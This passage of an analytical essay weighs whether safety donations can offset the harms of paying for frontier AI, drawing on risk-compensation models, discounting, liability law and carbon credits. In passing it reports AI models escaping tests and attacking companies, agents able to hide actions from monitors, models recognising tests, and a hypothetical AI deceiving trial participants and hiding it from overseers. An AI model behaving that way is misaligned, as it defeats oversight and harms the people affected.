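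Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, describes a *performance boundary*, beyond which improving performance further is impractical. If both developers in the example were already bold and had no bolder option, the breakthrough would have its full effect, cutting the total risk from 6% to 3%. Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary. Small safety improvements are riskier when developers are somewhat careful and still have room to speed up.

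Total risk can even rise in this model, as in Trammell's, but Modeling Cooperation considers that "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It happens only if the safety improvement works equally well at all levels of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Trammell's model similarly assumes that doubling *S* lets the lab double its capability without extra risk, however capable the system already is. A method that works on today's models but fails on much stronger ones would not have that effect. Trammell also expects compensation to be partial in most cases. Together with the evidence from cars, this makes losing part of the safety benefit the most plausible default for AI, though losing all of it is possible.

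In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants weren't running AI companies, but the finding fits the model's assumption that competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid.

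Competition also means that funding the most careful developer may not reduce the total risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their compute between safety and performance. In the model, giving one developer cheap enough compute made everyone safer, because that developer could win the race and still put a lot of compute into safety. Smaller subsidies usually reduced the risk if the developer was much more worried about safety than its rivals, but often increased it if the developer was only somewhat more worried. A subscription isn't a compute subsidy, but these results suggest that subscribing to a developer because it is slightly more careful than its rivals may not make AI safer.

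### OpenAI's slowdown

By August 2026 safety concerns were holding back at least one developer. After its models escaped from a test and attacked other companies in July, OpenAI stopped trial-and-error training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) that the company had always promised to act if it felt "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of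 safety and alignment".

OpenAI's chief scientist turned this into a general principle. "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety," wrote Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September. Scaling here means training AI with ever more compute. Pachocki also expects confidence in monitoring to become more and more of a bottleneck for AI progress in general. If that is right, anyone who improves monitoring also removes an obstacle to building more capable models, even if the research teaches developers nothing about capabilities. (That makes it a separate problem from spillovers.)

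OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Later that month, one of its research models got out onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training again. The upgrades it had made after the July attack had proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

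Better safeguards ended the second pause, and without them OpenAI would presumably have kept the training on hold for longer. The commenter's objection to Trammell is therefore weaker than it was in 2024. This doesn't prove that the safeguards made OpenAI take more risk than it had planned to, since it probably meant to train these models anyway.

### Safety progress under a risk limit

A rule like Pachocki's can protect the public well and still leave little for a donor to achieve. Suppose Trammell's lab must keep the probability of survival at 95% or more. With *S* at 4 and no rule, it chooses a capability of 3 and survival is 47%. Under the rule, it must stop at a capability of about 0.2, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 5%. If a charity then doubles the amount of safety work, the rule lets the lab raise capability to about 0.4. If the lab does so, the risk is still 5%, and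 the charity's work has only made the system more capable.

Much the same could happen with real safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If a donor paid for an equally good monitor that used half as much compute, the company could run about 9% more monitored work on the same computers and, at the same failure rate, would have about 9% more failures.

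Safety progress could still reduce risk under such a rule by shortening a dangerous period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that caps the hazard, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a month, the total risk is about 2.4% over 24 months and 1.8% over 18. A safety method that let a developer finish in 18 months would reduce the total risk by about 0.6 percentage points, provided that the danger ended then. The paper also includes a risk from each stretch of progress that going faster doesn't reduce. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a slower developer, which knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability but spends more months there.

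Pachocki's rule also depends on how confident people at the company feel, and the second escape showed that they can be wrong. A developer may become more confident because its models recognise tests and behave well in them. If the rule then allows more scaling, the public faces more risk than the developer thinks, as in the example of the lab that overestimates its safety work.

For this reason, funding people who look for dangers may lose less of its benefit than funding people who reassure developers. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Such a finding lowers a developer's confidence, and under Pachocki's rule it should slow scaling. Once the developer fixes the flaw, its confidence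 will recover, but it will be better justified.

Trammell suggests looking for safety work that greatly reduces the risk from systems developers would deploy anyway, but does less for those they are holding back out of fear. Combining safety work with a cap on capability would also help. A rule that allowed less risk each year would give the public part of the benefit of any safety progress, though a developer can loosen a rule it sets for itself.

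### Measuring the response

Developers' responses to safer AI are harder to study than drivers' responses to seat belt laws. Seat belt researchers could compare states that passed laws in different years, check that deaths had followed similar trends before the laws passed, and count pedestrian deaths separately. There are only a few AI developers, they can all read about a new safety method on the same day, and there has been no catastrophe to count. Trammell adds that a delayed response is easy to miss. A researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety method may wrongly conclude that nobody responded.

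Developers could still publish much of the necessary data. To detect risk compensation, they would need to record what they planned to train, release or permit before adopting a safety method, and what they did after adopting it. They would also need to report how often models took unauthorised actions, how much work the models did, and how much damage each incident caused. To detect crowding out, outsiders would need to know each developer's planned safety budget and what it spent.

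OpenAI has begun to publish figures on the pace of its work. Constantin reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that the company thinks such disclosures should eventually be mandatory. The figures would be more useful for studying how developers respond to safer AI if they came with the dates on which OpenAI introduced safeguards and the number of incidents before and after.

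With such data, the subscriber could correct her donation. Suppose a new method halves the rate of incidents from 100 to 50 per million tasks, and developers respond by having their models do 1.5 million tasks instead of a million. There are then 75 incidents instead of 50, so half the improvement is lost. If five cents of safety work would have offset a dollar of development without this response, she now needs to give ten. If developers doubled the number of tasks, there would still be 100 incidents, and no donation to such work would be large enough.

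## Lasting harms and harms that can be reversed

According to the fifth premise, the reduction in harm has to come in time, and the harm has to be repairable. A count of incidents does not measure timing, and it gives an attack that a hospital recovers from in a week the same weight as one that does damage for decades.

### Three kinds of harm

A *reversible harm* is one that people can stop and repair at a bounded cost. Suppose a chatbot helps criminals exploit a flaw in a hospital's booking software. The software company writes a patch, the hospital installs it and restores its records from a backup, and attacks through that flaw stop. The bill may be large, but it has an end. (If the criminals copied patients' records, nobody can reverse that part.)

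A *persistent harm* continues for a very long time after its cause has ended. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could cause such a harm because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. If the developer later discovers that the model gives good advice on making weapons, it can't delete those copies, whereas it could have switched the model off the same day if it had kept the weights to itself. However, better defences might eventually make the model's advice useless.

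An *irreversible harm* is a persistent harm that no later action can undo. Extinction is one example. Permanent loss of human control over AI is another, because the people who wanted to undo it would no longer be in charge. People could lose control gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even when a collapse takes a long time, near-term choices may determine whether it happens. A harm like this could become irreversible years before it did much damage, while there was still little to measure.

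### Two years or for ever

Suppose a harm costs society an amount *D* each year. If it stops after two years, it costs about 2*D*. If it never stops, the total depends on the discount rate, which is how quickly the weight given to a loss shrinks as the loss moves further into the future. At a discount rate *r*, a harm that lasts *T* years costs:

*D × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r*

For a harm that never ends, this becomes *D/r*, or 50*D* at a rate of 2%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses that rate in a simulation of how technology affects humanity's survival. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses 1.5% and 3%.

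| How long the harm lasts | Cost at 1.5% | Cost at 2% | Cost at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0*D* | 2.0*D* | 1.9*D* |
| 10 years | 9.3*D* | 9.1*D* | 8.6*D* |
| 35 years | 27*D* | 25*D* | 22*D* |
| For ever | 67*D* | 50*D* | 33*D* |

The choice of rate hardly matters for a harm that ends soon, but it doubles the cost of one that never ends. Some people think it is wrong to give suffering less weight just because it comes later. Without discounting, a permanent harm has no finite cost, and premise 2 fails. People who hold this view could still allow for the chance that something else would have ended the affected society anyway. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the permanent harm costs 1,000*D*.

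The subscriber therefore can't compare harms by their annual size alone. If her subscription adds a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent harm, and her charity prevents harms of the same annual size that last two years, then at a 2% discount rate the charity has to reduce the chance of a two-year harm by about 25 in a million to offset the subscription.

It is often unclear how long a harm will last. Suppose a harm costs *D* a year, with a 90% chance that people can end it within two years and a 10% chance that they never can. If the total cost is 2*D* in the first case and 50*D* in the second, the expected cost is 6.8*D*, of which 5*D* comes from the chance that the harm is permanent. A developer that estimates its externalities from incidents it has already cleaned up could miss most of that cost.

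### When help arrives late

Early help is also important when a harm is permanent, because nobody can repair the damage afterwards. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% each month, the chance of avoiding one for 24 months is 0.99^24, or 78.6%, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 21.4%.

| What safety work achieves | Probability of catastrophe within 24 months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% |
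| Halves the hazard at once | 11.3% |
| Halves the hazard after 12 months | 16.5% |
| Removes the hazard completely after 12 months | 11.4% |

Halving the hazard a year from now provides only about half the benefit of halving it today. Even eliminating the hazard a year from now does slightly less good than halving it today, so extra spending later can't make up for the delay.

The comparison would change if the danger grew over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period, so help that arrived after a year would come too late for less than a quarter of it. But nobody knows how near the most dangerous months are.

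Testing an existing model can reduce the hazard within weeks, while training a new safety researcher takes years. The subscriber can allow for the delay by donating first and subscribing later. To do the same, a developer would have to hold back a model until the safety work meant to offset it has produced results, which costs far more than just funding the work.

### The value of being able to stop

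In the 1970s, economists worked out why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of natural land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest. In both cases, a planner who waits may learn something that changes her decision before building makes it irreversible.

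A two-period example with invented numbers shows how this works. Going ahead with a project earns 10 in each period. There is an even chance that it also causes a loss of 40 in the second period, and after the first period everyone finds out whether it will. Waiting means earning nothing in the first period and then deciding whether to go ahead.

| Choice | Total if the project is harmless | Total if it is harmful | Average |
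|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, with the option of stopping | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Go ahead, with no way to stop | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The planner should start the project at once if she can stop it later, but wait if she can't, even though the project and its risks are the same in both cases.

Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain loss with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Suppose the possible loss is 36 instead of 40. Going ahead with no way to stop is then worth 2 on average. A planner who works only with averages treats the loss as a certain 18 in the second period. At that loss the project would never be worth starting later, so she values waiting at 0 and goes ahead. Waiting is actually worth 5, because half the time she would learn that the project is harmless and could then start it.

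This is a problem for premise 1 as well as premise 5. An offset calculated from expected harm uses the same kind of average, so it leaves out the value of keeping the decision open. In the example with a loss of 40, safety work would have to cut the chance of the loss from one half to one third for going ahead to be as good as waiting.

Money could also be spent on making it possible to stop the project, which would raise its value from 0 to 15 without making the loss any less likely. Safety work aimed only at prevention would have to cut the chance of the loss from one half to one eighth to add as much value. For AI, this favours paying for ways to withdraw a model quickly, or for releasing it to a few users at first.

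*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail when people care a great deal about keeping their consumption steady over time. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and a much more capable AI might save many of them.

If people can find out whether an AI system is dangerous only by building it, a planner learns nothing by waiting, and waiting in the example is worth nothing. A small trial might then be the best choice. It would be worth 6 if it earned 1 in the first period, revealed the danger and did no harm. But the trial also has to be reversible, and the models that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 attacked real companies.

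### Safety knowledge lasts too

Lasting harms weaken the case for offsets, but safety research can also have lasting benefits. If a discovery prevents harm worth *B* every year from now on, its present value is 50*B* at a 2% discount rate. Anthropic kept using its training on ethical advice in later models, so the benefit outlasted the experiments. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds that knowledge acquired early protects more of what follows.

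Safety knowledge tends to lose value, however, because a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. If the discovery loses 10% of its remaining value each year, it is worth about 8*B*, a sixth as much. Someone also has to keep using it for it to help, whereas published weights can keep doing harm without their developer's involvement.

### The same danger, sooner

A better argument for offsets is that her subscription money helps developers reach each new capability slightly earlier, and probably doesn't create a danger that would otherwise never have existed.

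If the danger comes from taking a risky step, the timing of the step may not matter much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model by Jones in which developing technology is like Russian roulette. If six steps each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 5.9%, whether a society takes them over six years or three.

The lasting harm from taking a step earlier is that it leaves less time to learn how to take it safely. Suppose a step would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe today, and safety research lowers that chance by a hundredth of its value each month. In a month, the chance would be 9.9%. Taking the step a month early therefore adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, whereas creating a danger that would not otherwise exist would add about 10.

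Losing a month is also a harm in itself. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers progress that makes life better sooner but also brings humanity's end forward. In that case, a year of life at today's quality is lost without replacement, and this loss outweighs the gain. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, losing a month shortens each person's expected life by about three days. But if the average person has 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes, an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk shortens it by about 15 days, so the added risk from lost learning is still the larger harm.

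On this view, the subscriber's offset could be small. At the earlier estimate of $1.15 of development per dollar, her $240 causes $276 of development, or 1.4 billionths of the industry's annual $200 billion. If 1% more spending makes progress half a percent faster, every later model arrives about a fiftieth of a second sooner. Outside funders pay about $59 for each second of safety research, so she could replace the lost learning for about $1.30. Counting the companies' own safety research would raise this figure, perhaps several times over. This calculation multiplies the safety budget by one half, whereas the subscription model of October 2025 multiplied it by 10 to 100.

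This calculation assumes that money can replace time. A few dollars might buy a fiftieth of a second's worth of extra research, but a developer that brings frontier AI forward by six months would have to pay for six months of the whole field's safety research. To catch up within six months, it would have to double the safety field's output, which money alone can't do that quickly.

Lost time may also matter more at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of general human-level work exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it as an assistant. Suppose research lowers the risk by 1% a month before then and by 10% in the first month after. Developers who build the system three months early and spend one extra month on safety before release end up with about 7% less risk, and still release it two months sooner. For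 many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to such a system and then pausing briefly. This advice depends on developers pausing even though rivals may be about to release their own systems.

### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can make humanity safer. They distinguish *transition risk*, which comes from developing new technology, from *state risk*, which comes from living with technology that already exists. Nuclear weapons, for example, pose a state risk every year, even if no one invents anything new.

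Suppose a society has to live through 20 years with a 0.5% annual risk of catastrophe before better technology makes it safe. Its total risk over those years is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 10 years and the total risk falls to 4.9%. If progress stops during the dangerous period, the annual risk continues and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

Growth can also help by making people richer. Richer people gain less from buying more and more from living longer, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the annual risk is now about 0.1%. It rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all the dangers its own technology creates. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

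This result applies to growth that speeds up every technology together. Money for a frontier developer mostly speeds up AI capabilities, while some safety work still takes as long as before. If the result did apply to the chatbot subscription, the subscription might reduce the total risk, and the subscriber would have nothing to offset.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks to a quarter of its starting value after one period and a ninth after two. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough and the chance is zero. Lost learning has the same effect, because capability speeds up and safety doesn't.

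The effect of speed on transition risk depends on how dangerous it is to take risky steps close together. If doubling the pace doubles the annual risk, the total stays the same, because the steps take half as long. If it makes each year four times as dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to study one result before the next experiment begins, the total doubles. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive "and may easily be high". They add in the same version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite when both kinds of risk are present. AI development could therefore be going too fast even if stopping would also be dangerous.

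Critics have also questioned whether wealth makes societies safer. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, one commenter argued that countries build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad that technology, rather than consumption, drives the main risks. The 2024 version of the paper allows for this by making risk rise with technology unless policy prevents it. It still assumes that policy makes the best trade-off between safety and consumption, and it acknowledges that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

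For AI, the disagreement is about whether a year of waiting removes more risk than it adds. Suppose the step has a 10% chance of catastrophe and other dangers carry the 0.1% annual risk from the simulation. A year of safety research lowers the AI risk by about 1.1 points, so waiting removes 11 times as much risk as it adds. Waiting would continue to reduce the total risk for about 20 years, until the AI risk was below 1%. If research lowered the AI risk by only a hundredth of its value each year, waiting would add about as much risk as it removed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that societies could also slow down other dangerous technologies, which would make waiting for AI safety less risky.

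Bostrom reaches a different answer by considering only people alive today and counting their deaths from all causes. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. If a successful AI system would prevent most of those deaths, waiting a year to remove 1.1 percentage points of AI risk is worse for them than accepting the risk. People who give weight to future generations will accept a much longer wait, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a delay.

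### When speed makes a harm permanent

The claim that faster AI development only makes the same danger arrive sooner holds only if people would have made the same choices later, and sometimes an extra month would have changed those choices.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in June, and a safety test in July shows that the model helps people make weapons. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, it could have withdrawn the model after a month, limiting the harm to about a twelfth of *D*. If the published copies stay dangerous for ten years, the harm is about 9*D*, more than a hundred times as much. The developer could have avoided the harm altogether by waiting for the test.

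Governments might also use extra time to stop a dangerous project. Suppose faster development brings the step with a 10% risk forward by a year, and there is a 5% chance that governments would have agreed during that year never to allow it. Losing that chance adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, on top of the 1.1 points from lost learning. If the chance of an agreement had been 50%, losing it would add 5 points. Safety research could replace some of the lost learning, but not the lost chance to stop the project.

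## Losses that no payment can make good

Some losses can't be made good with any amount of money. A developer whose safety work prevents only part of the harm it adds therefore can't always make up for the rest by paying the victims. So the other half of premise 5, that people can make good whatever harm remains, is false for some losses.

### Other means or other ends

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. One gives people other means to the same ends, as when someone who has gone blind gets an assistant to read to them. The other gives people different ends that satisfy them as much, as when a bereaved person gets an all-expenses-paid Mediterranean cruise. If the cruise left its recipient as well off as before the loss, many economists would see no difference between the two kinds and would choose the cheaper one.

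Goodin thinks that only the first kind can justify imposing a loss that would otherwise be wrong. The second kind leaves people as well off but, without their consent, makes them pursue different goals. If someone sells your house without asking you, you have a complaint even if the price was excellent and you might have agreed to the sale.

Goodin concludes that preventing the loss of something irreplaceable is better than paying compensation for it. A woman who spends $5,000 to cut her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5% seems to value a healthy breast at $100,000. But she might reasonably insure only her medical bills, because a larger payout wouldn't give her the breast back.

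### A job, a democracy and a species

If a translator loses her clients to AI, money can replace her income and training can give her another way to earn it. Both are compensation of the first kind, which is what most public schemes provide. Goodin cites a survey of 18 types of financial support for ill or injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost abilities, and the rest covered lost income and extra expenses.

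The translator may also have loved translating poetry, and a job in accounts doesn't replace that. Page and Heyward (2016), in *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, draw this distinction between things that serve an end and things that are part of it. Some Inuit groups hunt caribou for food, and if the herds decline, they can buy other food. But hunting is also part of a way of life they want to keep, and buying food doesn't preserve it.

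Suppose AI helps a small group take permanent control of a country. Elections are partly a means to good government, and the new rulers might build excellent hospitals. But many citizens also want to govern themselves, and elections are part of doing so. Hospitals or cash would be compensation of the second kind, like the cruise. *The Irreplaceability of Place*, about residents of small island states who lose their homeland, argues that neither kind of compensation can make up for that loss and that the second kind can even add to the harm. Money from the people who abolished the elections could easily add to the harm too, because it would look like a bribe.

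Human extinction would make compensation impossible, because no victim would be left to receive it, no court to award it and no company to pay it. A smaller catastrophe could also leave victims without a remedy if it destroyed the legal system or cost more than the company responsible could pay.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. Weil adds in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from being even larger.

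*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tests whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 figures, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, many start-ups plausibly couldn't, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Anthropic is much richer now, and its share sale alone was expected to raise about $79 billion. But a $1 trillion claim would still equal two thirds of its valuation, which would probably collapse after a disaster that large.

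Insurance covers very little of this gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits* reports that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. A company that sells AI insurance estimates that a catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). OpenAI's cover would pay for about 0.3% of that. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

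Making it easier to sue doesn't solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers liable, without proof of negligence, for a catastrophe that killed at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. But the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so a bankrupt company could still leave most victims unpaid. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would instead limit liability for disasters of about the same size if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

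### Charging for a disaster before it happens

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay in advance for the risk of losses that no later payment could make good. Tort law lets people sue those who injure them. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, and occasionally add punitive damages. Weil would have courts add punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

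In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000. The company pays $2.01 billion for $10 million of injuries.

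The extra $2 billion acts as a price, giving companies that expect such awards a reason to build safer systems or release them later. It doesn't compensate anyone for the catastrophe, which hasn't happened.

The proposal would require changes to US law. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of compensatory damages. In the example, the multiple is 200. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators and donors have to make the same kind of estimate, and that a jury would at least know how one system had failed.

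The proposal also works only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and a company can pay $20 billion for each one, courts can charge for a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion. If there are only ten, the limit is $200 billion. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so the US deaths alone in a human extinction would come to $3,400 trillion. Charging for them in full would take 170,000 near misses per extinction.

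Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the proposal's author acknowledges this danger and suggests allowing the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a system only if it got this insurance or persuaded investors to set aside enough money instead. Because so little insurance is available, a strict version of this rule could prevent some releases.

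Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such unpredictable awards would make companies more careful, since they might decide to spend on good lawyers instead of safety. Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that proved more common than the experts had predicted, and the government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The government could then spend the money on safety research, which would make the fee something like a compulsory offset. Unlike punitive damages, the fee doesn't depend on a near miss, but it would be too high or too low if the experts misjudged the risk.

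### Irreplaceable habitats

Governments already limit the use of offsets when builders destroy wildlife habitats, and for some habitats no offset is enough. Under the usual rules, a builder must first avoid what damage it can, for example by choosing another site. It must then reduce the rest, restore what it can, and only after that offset the remaining damage by creating or improving habitat elsewhere.

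In England, most new developments must increase the value of wildlife habitats by at least 10%, as measured by a government formula. Builders can't use gains under that formula to offset the loss of an irreplaceable habitat, such as woodland that has existed since at least 1600. Under the National Planning Policy Framework of December 2024, councils should refuse projects that would destroy or damage such habitats, unless there are "wholly exceptional reasons" and a suitable compensation strategy.

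A railway of great public value may be allowed to go through an ancient wood. The builder has to plant trees elsewhere, but the new trees don't count as equal to the old wood. When residents were surveyed about a proposed London airport, 8% said they wouldn't move at any price. Goodin similarly argues that the government might have been right to build the airport anyway, but couldn't have told those residents that its payments left them with nothing to complain about.

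A similar rule for AI would require a developer to avoid a danger if it could, perhaps by not training the model, and then to reduce any danger that remains, before claiming credit for safety work elsewhere. If the danger was extinction, the developer would have to justify the risk by the benefits of AI alone. But the comparison with habitats is imperfect, because a builder who clears a wood certainly destroys it, whereas a developer only raises the probability of extinction, which other work may lower.

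### Offsetting the end of the world

In the 2026 discussion of how much of a salary to donate, one participant claimed that nothing offsets creating something that could end the world. The participant also said that the amount needed is often far more than people who buy offsets would consider paying. This second claim, about price, is plausible for a developer, whose bill was $43 billion a year on the highest estimate given earlier.

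An offset made beforehand only has to lower the probability of losing everyone by as much as the subscription raises it. On Broome's argument, there is then no harm to compensate for. This is a reply to the stronger claim that no amount would be enough because nothing could make up for the loss of everyone. Goodin's preference for prevention supports the reply, though Goodin leaves open whether it is permissible to impose a risk of an irreplaceable loss.

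If no benefit could justify any increase in the probability of extinction, many ordinary activities would be wrong. Flying to a wedding might spread a new virus, and a biology teacher might train a future terrorist. Goodin thinks there are few, if any, pairs of goods for which we would refuse to trade even the smallest amount of the more valuable one for any amount of the other.

But a tiny probability of extinction can still be a serious harm. In the invented example, the subscription adds one chance in a trillion of extinction, or 0.008 expected deaths. That is the expected harm of driving about 670,000 miles on American roads, which have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. An average driver would take nearly 50 years to drive that far. If a billion subscribers each added the same risk, together they would add one chance in a thousand, so the subscriber can't dismiss her share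 just because it is small.

Even someone who puts avoiding extinction above everything else could accept her offset. They would not raise the chance of extinction to get a useful chatbot, but if her donation lowers that chance by slightly more than her subscription raises it, doing both makes extinction less likely than doing neither.

The two sides can therefore agree about how bad extinction is and still disagree about offsets. Suppose a developer's model adds one percentage point to the probability of extinction, and the developer pays for work that lowers the risk from a rival's model by the same amount. Supporters of the offset will say everyone is as safe as before. Critics who share Byrne's view will reply that if the developer's model ends the world, the developer has killed everyone, and no offset can excuse that. No evidence about the size of the risk would settle this moral disagreement.

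The two sides may also disagree about whether the developer can know that its payment removed a full percentage point of extinction risk. Extinction would leave no chance to correct a mistake, and the earlier result on irreversible decisions showed that calculations based on averages leave out the value of keeping that chance. If the subscriber's donation and the developer's payment each do half as much as they think, the subscriber leaves 0.004 expected deaths unoffset and can give more next year, while the developer leaves 40 million.

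## What makes an offset credible

The sixth premise is that safety spending is additional, meaning it would not have happened without the payment, and that other people can check it. Carbon credits are the best-studied attempt to meet this standard. A project that cuts emissions, for instance by protecting a forest, earns a credit for each tonne it claims to have kept out of the atmosphere. Companies buy these credits to offset their own emissions.

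### Seven conditions

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, say that the reductions behind a credit must be additional, cautiously measured, permanent and counted only once. *Understanding the Use of Carbon Credits by Companies* adds that an offset must be at least as large as the original harm, happen at about the same time and affect the same people. These standards and the disputes over donors' influence suggest seven conditions for AI offsets.

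1. *The work is additional.* The test is whether it would have gone ahead without the payment. A developer fails if it counts the cost of publishing the safety plans that California law already requires.
2. *The work acts on the harm the payer adds.* The payer should be able to name the risk it raises and explain how the work lowers that risk for the same people. A developer whose models break into hospitals' computers fails if it pays to retrain translators.
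3. *The payer pays before running the risk.* This is a matter of comparing dates. A founder fails by releasing a dangerous model now and promising to give away shares in ten years.
4. *The payer does not control the conclusions.* The researchers should be able to publish a damaging result and still expect funding next year. They can't if the developer may veto their report or drop them after a bad one.
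5. *The payer states the size of the offset, and outsiders can check it.* The estimate needs enough detail for a critic to show that it is wrong. A developer fails if it only says that it invests heavily in safety.
6. *The harm does not move elsewhere.* Carbon traders call this problem leakage, as when loggers who have to leave one forest cut down the next. The test is what other people do in response. If a developer pays a rival to cancel a dangerous training run, and the rival rents its chips to a third company that does the same run, the offset fails.
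7. *The benefit lasts as long as the harm.* A wildfire can release carbon that a credit was supposed to keep in the trees. A developer fails if it publishes a model's weights, which people can use indefinitely, and pays for two years of monitoring.

### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues looked for studies that compared carbon projects with a believable estimate of what would have happened without them, based for example on similar land or households outside the project. Among almost 65,000 search results, they found 14 such studies, covering 2,346 projects. For each type of project, they divided the reductions estimated in these studies by the number of credits issued. They then applied the results to almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued so far, partly by assuming that the projects studied were typical. They estimated that less than 16% of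 these credits represented real reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
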